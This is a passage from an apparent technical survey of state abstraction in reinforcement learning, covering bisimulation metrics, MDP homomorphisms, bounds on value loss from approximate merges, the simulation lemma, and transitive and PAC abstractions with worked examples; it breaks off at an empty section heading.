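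The second iteration takes the next states into account. Going from C leads to the desk with probability 0.8 and back to C with probability 0.2. Going from D leads to the desk with probability 0.7 and back to D with probability 0.3. To turn the first distribution into the second with the least movement, measured as probability times first-iteration distance, we leave 0.7 at the desk, move 0.1 from the desk to D, and move 0.2 from C to D. The total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.1, and multiplying by γ gives 0.09 for going. Waiting gives 0, so the distance between C and D is the maximum of the two, 0.09.

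The corridors are still at distance 0 after two iterations, because the doors they lead to were at distance 0 after the first. In the third iteration, 0.4 of the probability has to move between C and D, which are 0.09 apart, so the distance between A and B becomes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.09 ≈ 0.032.

| Pair | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Limit | Difference in V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and D | 1 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
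| C and D | 0 | 0.09 | 0.131 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. If d(s, t) = 0, the rewards match and W_d is zero for every action. Ferns and colleagues prove that W_d is zero only when both distributions give the same probability to each set of states at distance zero from one another, as bisimulation requires.

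### The bound on optimal values

The distance also limits how much optimal values can differ:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof is by induction on the rounds of value iteration and the distance computation. Both start at zero, so the bound holds at the start. Suppose it holds after n rounds, so that V_n differs between any two states u and v by at most d_n(u, v). Moving an amount of probability p from u to v then changes the expected value of V_n by at most p × d_n(u, v). The expected values of V_n under two distributions therefore differ by at most W_(d_n), the smallest total of p × d_n(u, v) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other.

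For each action, the one-step value estimates of s and t differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times that transport cost, which is at most d_(n+1)(s, t). The bound still holds after taking the best action in each state, so it holds in every round and in the limit.

In the delivery example, the bound is exact because going is the best action everywhere and also the action under which the places differ most. The bound can be far from exact in other problems. In the Upworld grid whose top left cell earns 0.99, the distance between that cell and its neighbour is 0.2, although their optimal values differ by only 0.01. An agent that kept moving up in the top left cell would lose 0.01 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2. The metric includes this loss even though an optimal agent would step right and avoid it.

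Even so, the metric restores the Upworld groups. Cells in the same row are at most 0.2 apart, and cells in different rows are at least 13.9 apart, so any threshold between these numbers separates the cells into the 10 rows.

However, the distances between rows greatly overestimate the differences in V*. V* differs by only 0.70 between the bottom two rows, but the distance between them is about 14. That distance comes from a plan that moves up until one agent is in the top row and the other is just below it, then moves sideways forever, so that one agent earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. The top two rows have almost the same V*, but they are about 20 apart, the largest distance possible. A rising threshold would therefore merge all eight rows below the top two first, even though V* ranges from about 13 to 19 in those eight rows.

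### What the distance costs to compute

Each iteration solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Ferns and colleagues give a total running time on the order of |A||S|⁴ log|S| × (ln δ/ln γ) to reach an error of δ on their scale from 0 to 1. For Upworld, with δ = 0.01, the method needs about 90 iterations over 780 pairs and three actions, or about 210,000 transport problems. Computing the exact partition takes about 210,000 basic arithmetic operations.

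A faster version treats all pairs of states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart, which reduces the transport problem to a simple sum. In the delivery example with the changed door, this version puts corridors A and B at a distance of 9, although their optimal values differ by 0.054. Waiting keeps the robot in its own corridor, and this version uses the full distance, 10, for moving probability between the two corridors, no matter how alike they are. Discounting reduces this to 9. On a 5 × 5 grid, Ferns and colleagues found this version 100 to 10,000 times faster than the other, but with γ = 0.9 it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging all 25 cells as they raised the threshold.

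Sampling is another way to save effort. Ferns (2007) describes a method that draws a few next states for each state and action, then pairs up the two samples so that the total distance between them is smallest. This is easier than solving a general transport problem. On a grid task with 36 states and γ = 0.9, sampling took 86 seconds and the exact method took 41, but sampling used about 80 kilobytes of memory and the exact method used 80 megabytes. With 100 states, the exact method ran out of memory, while sampling took 11 minutes. Sampling took 44 minutes with 196 states. Merges based on the sampled distances were about as good as those based on exact ones.

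Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, treats computing a bisimulation metric as a game between two players. One chooses actions that make the two states look as different as possible, and the other chooses how to match up their next states to keep the distance small. The metric is then the solution of a robust MDP, a decision problem in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set. Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, can replace the usual iteration.

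On grids from Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, the new policy iteration took 15 seconds for 25 cells, and the usual iteration took 333. For 100 cells, they took 392 and 5,298 seconds. For 400 cells, the usual iteration reached its two-hour limit without finishing, and policy iteration ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes, because the robust MDP has one state for each of the 160,000 pairs of cells.

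An ordinary planner can solve an MDP with 400 states in much less time than this, so computing the exact metric to shrink one known MDP is not worthwhile. In practice, the metric has mainly been used as a target for neural networks that learn to place similar images close together, which the section on images covers.

### Actions with different names

Bisimulation compares what the same action does in two states. For example, suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of five cells, and the task ends with a reward of 1 when it reaches the middle cell. The two end cells are mirror images, but moving right leads towards the reward from the left one and into a wall from the right one. None of the five criteria merges them, because even the loosest requires the same action to be best in both.

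An MDP homomorphism, which Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto introduced, allows the actions to be renamed. It consists of a function f that sends each state to a group and, for each state s, a function g_s that sends each action to an action of the smaller MDP. Writing R′ and T′ for the rewards and transitions of the smaller MDP, the conditions are

R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)) and Σ_(s′ in g) T(s′ | s, a) = T′(g | f(s), g_s(a)) for every group g.

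In the corridor, renaming the actions "towards the middle" and "away from the middle" reduces the five cells to three groups. The agent plans with the renamed actions and then translates them back. "Towards" means right in one half and left in the other, so the agent has to store the translation as well as the groups.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives walking as an example. Moving the free leg forward means commanding the right leg when the left foot is on the ground, and the left leg when the right foot is on the ground.

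Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, describe the same merges with a relation called lax bisimulation. Two states are related if every action in either state has a matching action in the other, with the same reward and the same probability of entering each group. They prove that two states are related exactly when some homomorphism merges them.

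*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) restates Ravindran's result that bisimulations and homomorphisms have the same expressive power. This holds only if the definition of bisimulation lets an action in one state match a different action in another. The corridor is a counterexample when actions must match by name.

Taylor and colleagues also define a distance that allows for renaming. It first measures how far apart two state-action pairs are,

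δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ W_d(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, b)),

and then matches each action in one state with the closest action in the other. The distance between the states is the worst of these matches in either direction:

d(s, t) = max { max_a min_b δ((s, a), (t, b)), max_b min_a δ((s, a), (t, b)) }.

This distance is never larger than the ordinary one, because an action's best match is at least as close as the action with the same name. Taylor and colleagues prove that it still bounds the difference in V*, so its bound is at least as tight. The distance takes more computation, because each iteration compares every action in one state with every action in the other.

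Taylor and colleagues tested both distances on a cross-shaped grid with a reward in the centre and four arms of six cells each. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8, and no two of the 25 cells are bisimilar. As the merging threshold rose, the number of groups under the new distance quickly fell to six or seven. The natural grouping has seven, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though they can behave quite differently. They gave the new distance half the threshold of the ordinary metric so that the comparison would not favour it, since its guarantee for merged states is weaker by a factor of two.

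Whether two states are bisimilar also depends on the available actions. If an Upworld agent could only move up, the top two rows would be bisimilar, because only the sideways moves distinguish them. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are policies that run for several steps before the agent chooses again. Merged states must offer the same skills, and each skill must have the same expected discounted reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group, whichever of the merged states it starts from.

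Huang and colleagues prove that a merge that is valid for a set of skills stays valid when the agent chains those skills into longer ones. A planner that uses only the longer skills may be able to merge more states. For example, a driver needs to know which lane the car is in to plan the next turn, but not to choose which shop to go to. In their experiments on simulated navigation, the planner's state needed less information as the skills became longer, mainly because it could leave out details of the robot's posture.

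### Following one policy

The ordinary metric overstates the differences between Upworld's rows because it considers every action, including those that no sensible agent would take. Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a version in 2020 that considers only what a given policy π does:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W_(d^π)(T^π(· | s), T^π(· | t)).

Here R^π(s) is the expected reward in s when the agent follows π, and T^π(· | s) is the distribution of its next state. This definition has no maximum over actions, and the same induction as before shows that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t).

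For the policy that always moves up in the original Upworld grid, the distance between the bottom two rows is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. This equals the difference in their values, whereas the ordinary metric gave about 14. This policy also changes the exact groups. The original grid needs 9, and the grid with the changed top left cell needs 19 instead of 40 because columns two to four never lead to that cell.

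Dean and Givan had already used exact groups for a single policy in 1997. They altered the MDP so that any action the policy would not take did nothing, and ran their splitting algorithm on the result. They showed that an earlier method for evaluating policies on tasks described by variables was equivalent to this procedure, except that its splitting step sometimes split groups more than necessary.

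Two states that are close under one policy π can have very different values under another, so the distance is a safe basis for evaluating π but not for improving it. In the five-cell corridor, the two end cells are at distance zero under the optimal policy because both are two steps from the reward. An agent that merged them without renaming the actions would have to move in the same direction from both, and from one of them it would walk into the wall. The distances also change with the policy, so an agent that keeps improving its policy has to keep recomputing them.

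## Bounding the reward lost when merged states are only roughly alike

Changing one reward in Upworld from 1 to 0.99 broke its 10 groups into 40 under bisimulation, although it barely changed the optimal values. Abel and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance. An approximate abstraction merges states whose chosen quantity differs by at most ε. In their main case, that quantity is Q*, so φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) is allowed only if

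|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

In the changed Upworld, Q* differs by less than 0.02 between cells in the same row and by about 0.7 or more between rows, so a tolerance of 0.02 restores the 10 groups. With equal weights, however, all actions in the top group look equally good, so the agent may settle in the cell with reward 0.99 and lose up to 0.19 out of a possible 20.

### The bound and its proof

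Abel and colleagues prove that, for any weights, the optimal policy of the abstract MDP has a value loss in the ground MDP of at most

V*(s) − V^(π_φ)(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps.

1. **The abstract Q-values are close to Q\*.** Consider a process that follows the abstract MDP for the first n steps and the ground MDP afterwards. With n = 1, the value of an action in a group is the weighted average of its members' Q* values, so it is within ε of each of them. Every further step in the abstract MDP adds another averaging error of at most ε, discounted by how late it comes. The total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The first factor of 1/(1 − γ) therefore comes from errors that build up in the value estimates.

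2. **The chosen action is close to optimal for one step.** The planner picks the action with the highest abstract value. It may overestimate that action by ε/(1 − γ) and underestimate the best action by the same amount. The chosen action's Q* is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below V*(s).

3. **The agent can make this mistake at every step.** Suppose it follows the abstract policy for n steps and acts optimally afterwards. Each of the n steps loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), discounted. Letting n grow multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

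With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the abstract Q-values are off by at most 0.2, one choice loses at most 0.4, and the whole policy loses at most 8. The bound on the policy's loss reaches 20, the largest possible value, when ε = (1 − γ)/2 = 0.025, and above that it gives no information. This threshold falls to 0.005 when γ = 0.99.

Step 1 also holds under a weaker condition. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves the same limit of ε/(1 − γ) on the value estimates, requiring only that V* differ by at most ε within each group. The planner in that result shares value estimates within a group but chooses an action for each ground state separately. The two ends of the five-cell corridor could then share an estimate and still step in opposite directions, but the agent would need a model of the ground MDP to choose its actions.

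### An example that loses almost everything

In the changed Upworld, the bound on the loss is 16, but the actual loss is at most 0.19. In other tasks, the loss comes much closer to the bound.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and an agent is in a home state. Staying there gives a reward of 0.09. Leaving gives no reward and leads to state u, where every action gives no reward and leads home. In a third state, v, every action gives a reward of 0.0955 and leads to u. Staying home forever has value 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, so u has value 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.71 and v has value 0.0955 + 0.95 × 1.71 = 1.72. These values differ by 0.01, so u and v can merge when ε = 0.01.

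If the weighting function gives all the weight to v, the merged group appears to earn 0.0955 and lead back to itself. Its abstract value is 0.0955/0.05 = 1.91, which is 0.2 too high for u, the largest error that step 1 allows. Leaving home now looks worth 0.95 × 1.91 = 1.81, slightly more than staying. The agent therefore cycles between home and u without earning anything, and loses the full 1.8 that was available.

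Raising the reward for staying to just under 0.0974, and adjusting the reward in v to keep the gap at 0.01, increases the loss to almost 1.95. In general, the loss in examples of this kind can be up to γε/((1 + γ)(1 − γ)²). When γ is close to 1, this is about a quarter of the bound, so no proof could improve the bound by much more than a factor of four without further assumptions.

### Merging on similar rewards and transitions

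The test on Q* requires solving the task first, so Abel and colleagues also analyse an approximate form of bisimulation. It allows two states to merge if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε and their probabilities of entering each group differ by at most ε.

Small differences of this kind can produce large differences in value. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) gives an example with two merged states. In the first, one action gives a reward of ε at every step and the other gives none. In the second, the action that was rewarded in the first state gives no reward, and the other has probability ε per step of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the first state has value 0.2 and the second 3.36.

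With equal weights, the second action looks better for the group, so the agent takes it in both states and loses ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 in the first state. Changing the weights cannot remove the loss, because the two states need different actions. Taking the first action in both would lose all 3.36 in the second state.

Abel and colleagues' original bound for these merges is

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

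where |S| is the number of ground states. They reach it by first bounding how far apart the merged states' Q* values can be and then applying the bound for similar Q*, which adds two more factors of 1/(1 − γ). However, the first part of this argument has a mistake. Two states may have the same probability of entering a group but reach different members of it, and those members can have different optimal values.

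Taïga and colleagues correct the proof by using abstract values, which are the same for every member of a group. Moving probability between members of the same group then makes no difference. Entering each of the n groups with a probability that is wrong by at most ε changes the expected value by at most nε/(1 − γ). Adding the error in rewards and summing over future steps gives the gap between ground and abstract values. The same limit applies to the value of the chosen policy, so the total loss is at most twice the gap:

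2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)².

This removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and replaces the number of ground states with the number of groups, n. Abel adopted the correction in his dissertation.

Abel and colleagues also consider merging states based on their relative Q* values. One rule divides each action's Q* value by the sum over all actions and requires the resulting shares to differ by at most ε. This rule alone could merge states whose values have the same proportions but different sizes. However, the guarantee also requires the sums to differ by at most kε for some constant k, which rules out most such merges when k is small. The loss in value is then at most 2ε(|A|/(1 − γ) + k)/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions.

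The other test uses Boltzmann probabilities, which are proportional to e^Q*. The proof of its bound replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate only when x is close to zero, but Q* can be as high as 20 when γ = 0.95. Suppose one state has Q* values of 20 and 0 for two actions, and another has 19.999 and 13. Their Boltzmann probabilities differ by less than 0.001 and their sums of e^Q* over the two actions are almost identical, but the second action's Q* differs by 13. The proof would limit this difference to about 0.04, so its guarantee does not hold as stated.

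| States merge on | Bound on value loss | Bound reaches 20 at ε = | Size assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 0.025 | any |
| Rewards and transitions, original | 2ε(1 + γ(\|S\| − 1))/(1 − γ)³ | 0.00003 | 40 ground states |
| Rewards and transitions, corrected | 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)² | 0.0026 | 10 groups |
| Shares of total Q* | 2ε(\|A\|/(1 − γ) + k)/(1 − γ)² | 0.0004 | 3 actions, k = 0 |

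### The simulation lemma

The corrected bound depends on the number of groups, n, because the test limits the error for each group separately, and these errors can add up. Limiting the total error instead removes this dependence. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh used a limit on the total error in their simulation lemma, which they introduced in 2002 to study exploration with an imperfect model.

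The lemma compares the value of one policy in two MDPs with the same states and actions. Their rewards differ by at most ε_R, and for each state and action their next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_T in total, adding up the absolute differences. The values of the policy then differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The second term is ε_T/2, the probability that ends up in the wrong place, times the largest possible future value, summed over time. The standard proof adds the same misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability.

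Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two state distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Where the distributions overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere, the difference is at most 1. Adding these over time gives

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

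With γ = 0.95, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1, the original lemma gives a bound of 19 and the sharper one gives 9.7. With ε_T = 0.2, the original gives 38, which is more than the largest possible value, and the sharper one gives 13.1. The two nearly agree when the errors are very small, because the original is the linear approximation to the sharper bound around zero error.

Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound is possible under these conditions. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. In the imperfect model, that state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and, at each step, has probability ε_T/2 of leading to a state where all future rewards are 0. The difference between the state's true value and its value in the model exactly equals the new bound.

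To apply the lemma to a merge, we can build a model on the ground states that gives each state its group's average reward and average probabilities of entering each group. The abstract policy is optimal in this model. Its value loss in the ground MDP is at most twice the lemma's bound, because the model's values for the true optimal policy and the abstract policy can each be off by up to that bound.

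With 10 groups and a tolerance of 0.01 on rewards and on each group's probability, the total transition error is at most 0.1. Doubling the sharper bound then limits the loss to 19.7, compared with 76 under the corrected bound from the previous section. If the total transition error is at most 0.01, the same calculation limits the loss to 3.8, however many groups there are.

### How the weights change the loss

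All these bounds must hold for the worst possible weights, but in the home example the agent fails only if v has more than 99.5 per cent of the weight. With equal weights, the merged group is worth 1.72, leaving home looks worth 1.63, and the agent correctly stays.

*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) reports two findings from Benjamin Van Roy's 2006 work. The quality of the policy obtained from merged states can depend critically on the weights, and approximate value iteration with fixed weights can lose an amount of reward per step that grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

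The home example shows why weights based on the agent's own visits can help. If the agent keeps leaving home, it visits u and never v, so all the weight would go to u. The agent would then value the group at 1.71 and stay home.

Russo proves a stronger guarantee for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps to increase its actual total reward. If a policy must treat merged states alike and no small change within that limit improves it, its value loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound lacks the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 it is 0.4 instead of 8.

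Here, however, ε must bound the differences in Q-values within groups for every policy that treats merged states alike, not only for the optimal policy. In the home example, a policy that always leaves makes u worth 0 and v worth 0.0955, so ε is 0.0955 rather than 0.01 and the guarantee is 3.8. The result also requires the agent's starting states to include every group, and it does not account for errors from limited data or from stopping the search early.

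Russo compares this with approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates the current policy's values on merged states and then switches to the actions that look best. In the example, each group pairs two states along a chain. Moving along the chain has no cost and eventually leads to a state where staying has no cost either. Staying anywhere else has a cost at every step, which is higher further from the end. In one state of each pair, staying costs ε less than in the other.

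With equal weights, approximate policy iteration underestimates the cost of staying and ends up alternating between two policies that both incur a high cost forever. On a long enough chain, the loss per step is at least γε/(4(1 − γ)), or about 25ε when γ = 0.99. Policy gradient is guaranteed to lose at most 2ε per step, and in Russo's simulation with 200 states it reached the optimal policy. Weighting states by how often the current policy visits them is not enough to fix approximate policy iteration. Russo gives another example where the method still fails with this weighting, because it also needs to change its policy gradually.

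A planner that knows the ground model can check a particular merge after solving the abstract model. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) define the mismatch at each ground state and action as the difference between the abstract Q-value and the reward plus γ times the expected abstract value of the next state. If the largest mismatch is Δ, the value loss is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). This bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the abstract values already include the errors that build up over time. Measuring the mismatch with V* instead gives 2Δ/(1 − γ)², as in the bound for similar Q*.

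In the home example with equal weights, Δ is 0.0095 and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.38, while the true loss is zero. With all the weight on v, Δ rises to 0.186 and the guaranteed limit to 7.4, a sign that something may be wrong. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) uses a related estimate to decide which groups to split or merge. It has a separate term for the loss from making all states in a group act alike.

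### Why the smallest abstraction is hard to find

A larger tolerance allows more merges, but it does not determine which ones to make. Suppose four states have Q* values of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 for their only action, and ε = 0.01. Each state can merge with its neighbours but not with states further away. Pairing the first two and the last two gives two groups, while pairing only the middle two gives three. Exact equality never causes this problem, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

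Finding the smallest approximate abstraction based on Q* is NP-hard with two actions, even for a planner that already knows Q*. Each state is then a point whose coordinates are its two Q* values, and states can form a group if their points fit inside a square with sides of length ε. Covering a set of points with as few such squares as possible is a known NP-hard problem. Any set of points with coordinates between 0 and 1 can arise in an MDP, since each action could give the required reward and end the task. The problem is easy with one action, because the planner can sort the states by Q*, start a group at the lowest value, add every state within ε of it, and repeat with the rest.

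This adds to Even-Dar and Mansour's hardness result for similar rewards and transitions, which Abel cites as a limit on approximate abstraction in general. In practice, planners use a greedy method that puts each state in turn into a group it fits, or starts a new group. The result depends on the order of the states. In the example above, starting with the first two states gives two groups, while starting with the middle two gives three. To join a group, a state must be within ε of every member, or the group could grow along the chain until it contained all four states. Another solution is to divide the range of Q* into fixed intervals, which the next section covers.

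### What happened in experiments

Abel and colleagues tested merging states with similar Q* values, using γ = 0.95. For each task, they computed Q*, merged states greedily in a random order, weighted the members of each group equally and solved the abstract MDP. They recorded the number of groups and the value of the resulting policy from the starting state. They ran 200 trials for each setting of Taxi and the random MDPs, and 20 for the other tasks.

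| Task | Design | Result as ε rises |
|---|---|---|
| NChain | 10 states in a line. Going back to the start pays 0.2, and reaching the last state pays 1. Each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2. | Fewer groups, with no loss of value |
| Minefield | 10 × 4 grid with a 0.01 chance of slipping. Moving up in the top row pays 1, entering one of 5 mines pays 0, and other moves pay 0.2. | Fewer groups, with very little loss |
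| Taxi | A version of the passenger-delivery task that Jong and Stone used. | Little change at first, then a sudden drop in both groups and value |
| Random | 100 states and 3 actions, each leading to one of two random states with equal probability. | Groups and value fall gradually |

In Taxi, the number of groups and the value hardly changed until ε reached about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of groups fell while the policy kept its full value. Beyond 0.025, further merging reduced the value. Elsewhere, Abel and colleagues say that the number of groups and the value both start to drop at 0.02. The bound also stops being informative at 0.025, but this is a coincidence, because that threshold depends only on γ, while the point where the value starts to drop in Taxi depends on the task's layout and rewards.

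Taxi fails suddenly because the agent earns its reward only by reaching a goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two cells are each 30 steps from the goal, but the agent must go left from one and right from the other. A step in the correct direction is worth 0.95²⁹ = 0.226. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, so it is worth 0.95³¹ = 0.204. The cells' Q* values therefore differ by 0.022 for both left and right. The cells must stay separate at ε = 0.02 but can merge at ε = 0.025.

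After the merge, the agent moves in the same direction from both cells. From one of them, it moves away from the goal, then back again, and repeats this for ever without earning anything, so the value of that cell drops straight from 0.226 to 0. Discounting makes the Q* differences smaller further from the goal, so as the tolerance rises, the first conflicting cells to merge are those far away. If the agent has to pass through one of them, it never reaches the goal.

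In the random MDPs, the reward doesn't depend on following one particular route. A poor choice leads to another random state, where the agent can still choose a good action, and many policies are nearly optimal. Each extra merge therefore reduces the reward slightly. With ε = 0, these MDPs kept all 100 states because no two had the same Q* values, so reducing the number of states required accepting some error.

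The tasks are small, and the experiments used Q* to build the groups, so they measure how much merging a tolerance allows, not how much experience a learner would save. They also show that ε alone predicts the loss poorly. A designer who raises the tolerance on a task with a single goal should measure the policy's value at each setting, because good results at one setting do not mean a slightly higher one is safe.

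## Building one abstraction for many tasks: transitive and PAC abstractions

Finding groups from Q* requires solving a task first, so it is worthwhile only if the same groups are useful in other tasks. The transfer procedure described earlier, which keeps every state variable that any solved task needed, relies on such reuse, but it gives no rule for how many tasks to solve first. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) gives such a rule. It also replaces the previous section's tolerance test with one that lets a program compute the groups quickly.

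### The lifelong setting

In their setting, every task has the same states, actions and discount factor. Only the reward and transition functions differ, and they are drawn from a fixed probability distribution D that the agent does not know. The agent repeatedly draws a task and acts in it for H steps. A robot that works in one building but makes a different delivery each day is a rough example. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*, a 2017 workshop paper by Abel, Arumugam and the same two colleagues, kept the transitions fixed and let only the rewards vary.

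Because every task has the same states, a function φ found in one task can be applied in the next, even though Q* changes. The distribution of tasks, however, never changes. Khetarpal and colleagues use "continual" and "lifelong" for the harder case in which the mix of tasks shifts over time. Abel's (2018) blog post *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the paper, lists the fixed distribution among the work's limitations.

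### Buckets instead of a tolerance

A transitive abstraction avoids the chains of neighbouring states that make the tolerance test awkward. It cuts the range of Q* into intervals, or buckets, of width d. Two states may merge if, for every action, their Q* values fall in the same bucket:

⌈Q*(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number. If A shares its buckets with B, and B with C, then A shares them with C.

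The clustering procedure takes each pair of states in turn:

1. If the pair passes the test and neither state has a group yet, make a new group of the two.
2. If the pair passes and only one state has a group, add the other state to it.
3. If the pair passes and the states are in different groups, join the groups.
4. If the pair fails, give each state that has no group a group of its own.

The procedure makes on the order of |S|² tests, or 780 for Upworld's 40 cells. It finds the fewest groups the test allows, because every pair that passes ends up together and transitivity ensures that merging groups never joins a failing pair. With a tolerance test, rule 3 could join a chain of states whose ends are far apart.

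Abel's blog post explains the difference with a graph in which a line joins each pair of states that may merge. A valid group is a clique, a set of states that are all joined to one another. Finding the fewest cliques that cover a graph is NP-hard. When the test is transitive, the graph consists of separate cliques, and each one becomes a group.

Buckets also allow a faster method than testing pairs of states. In *Solving K-MDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020) compute each state's list of bucket numbers once and group states with identical lists. For Upworld, this takes 120 roundings, one for each cell and action.

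Two values in the same bucket differ by at most d, so every bucket merge is also a merge with tolerance ε = d. The bound from the previous section therefore applies, and the value loss is at most 2d·RMax/(1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest reward.

### Nearly equal states on either side of a boundary

Buckets can separate two states that are almost the same, because a boundary may fall between their values. In the Upworld grid whose top left cell earns 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 gives 10 groups, one for each row. Buckets of width 0.02 give more, because they split some of the rows. In the sixth row from the bottom, moving up is worth 17.139 in the first cell and 17.148 in the other three. A boundary at 17.14 falls between these values, so the first cell gets a group of its own. In the fifth row, the values are 16.282 and 16.290. They differ by almost as much, but both lie between the boundaries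 at 16.28 and 16.30, so the row stays whole.

In general, the bucket merge has at most 2^|A| times as many groups as the smallest merge with tolerance ε = d, where |A| is the number of actions. With one action, the values in a group of the smallest merge span at most d, so at most one bucket boundary can split the group into two pieces. Each further action at most doubles the number of pieces. The factor 2^|A| is 8 for Upworld's three actions and more than a thousand for ten.

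The limit can be reached with one action. The four states in the previous section's example, with values from 1.00 to 1.03, need two groups with a tolerance of 0.01 but four buckets of width 0.01, because values 0.01 apart cannot share a bucket.

The extra groups mattered less in experiments than the limit suggests. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues wanted policies simple enough for wildlife managers to read, so they set a maximum number of groups and searched for the smallest tolerance or bucket width that stayed within it. On random MDPs with ten actions, they compared buckets with an exact solution of the clique problem. The table gives the average percentage loss in value for 500 states.

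| Most groups allowed | Exact clique solution | Buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 83 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

With 200 states, buckets did better than the exact solution at the largest number of groups and worse at the two smaller numbers. The exact solution minimises the tolerance, which limits the worst possible loss but gives little information about the actual loss. The exact solution also ran out of memory above 500 states.

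Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues did better than both with a test that merges states with the same best action and the same bucket for V*, a rounded version of the fourth criterion in the section on what merged states must share. It lost 0.0 per cent on every set of random MDPs. On a model of mosquito control with 6,097 states, merging down to at most 102 groups lost 0.7 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for buckets of Q*. With only 10 groups allowed, the test could not produce a valid merge, and buckets of Q* lost 97.8 per cent.

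The loss bound for Q* buckets does not hold for this test under every choice of weights, although Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues also state that it extends to the test. The top two rows of the original Upworld merge under this test however narrow the buckets are. When all the weight falls on the top row, the tie described earlier arises, and an agent in the lower of the two rows can lose all 20.

### PAC abstractions

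Buckets make the groups for one task easy to find. A PAC abstraction extends a merging test, based on buckets or a tolerance, to the whole distribution of tasks, D. It should merge two states if the probability that they pass the test in a task drawn from D is at least 1 − δ, and keep them apart otherwise.

An agent that has seen only some of the tasks cannot know p exactly, so the definition allows two kinds of error. The threshold on p may be off in either direction by some ε smaller than δ, and the decision about each pair may be wrong with probability up to δ. The same δ limits both the share of tasks in which a merge may fail and the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a wrong decision.

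To build the abstraction, the agent draws m tasks, solves each one and records which pairs of states pass the test. For each pair, it computes the fraction p̂ of the sampled tasks in which the pair passed, and it merges the pair if p̂ is at least 1 − δ. Abel and colleagues prove that

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε²

tasks are enough. With δ = ε = 0.1, that is 300 tasks.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true average. For one pair, the probability that p̂ is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), so 150 tasks would be enough for one pair. With 300 tasks, the probability is at most 0.5 per cent.

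The workshop paper used a more cautious rule, estimating p to within δ/2 and merging a pair only if p̂ − δ/2 was at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, this takes 600 tasks and merges only pairs that passed in at least 95 per cent of them, so a merged pair very probably passes in at least 90 per cent of all tasks. The 2018 rule can merge a pair with an estimate of 0.9, which may be off by 0.1, so the true rate may be as low as 0.8.

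### The expected loss

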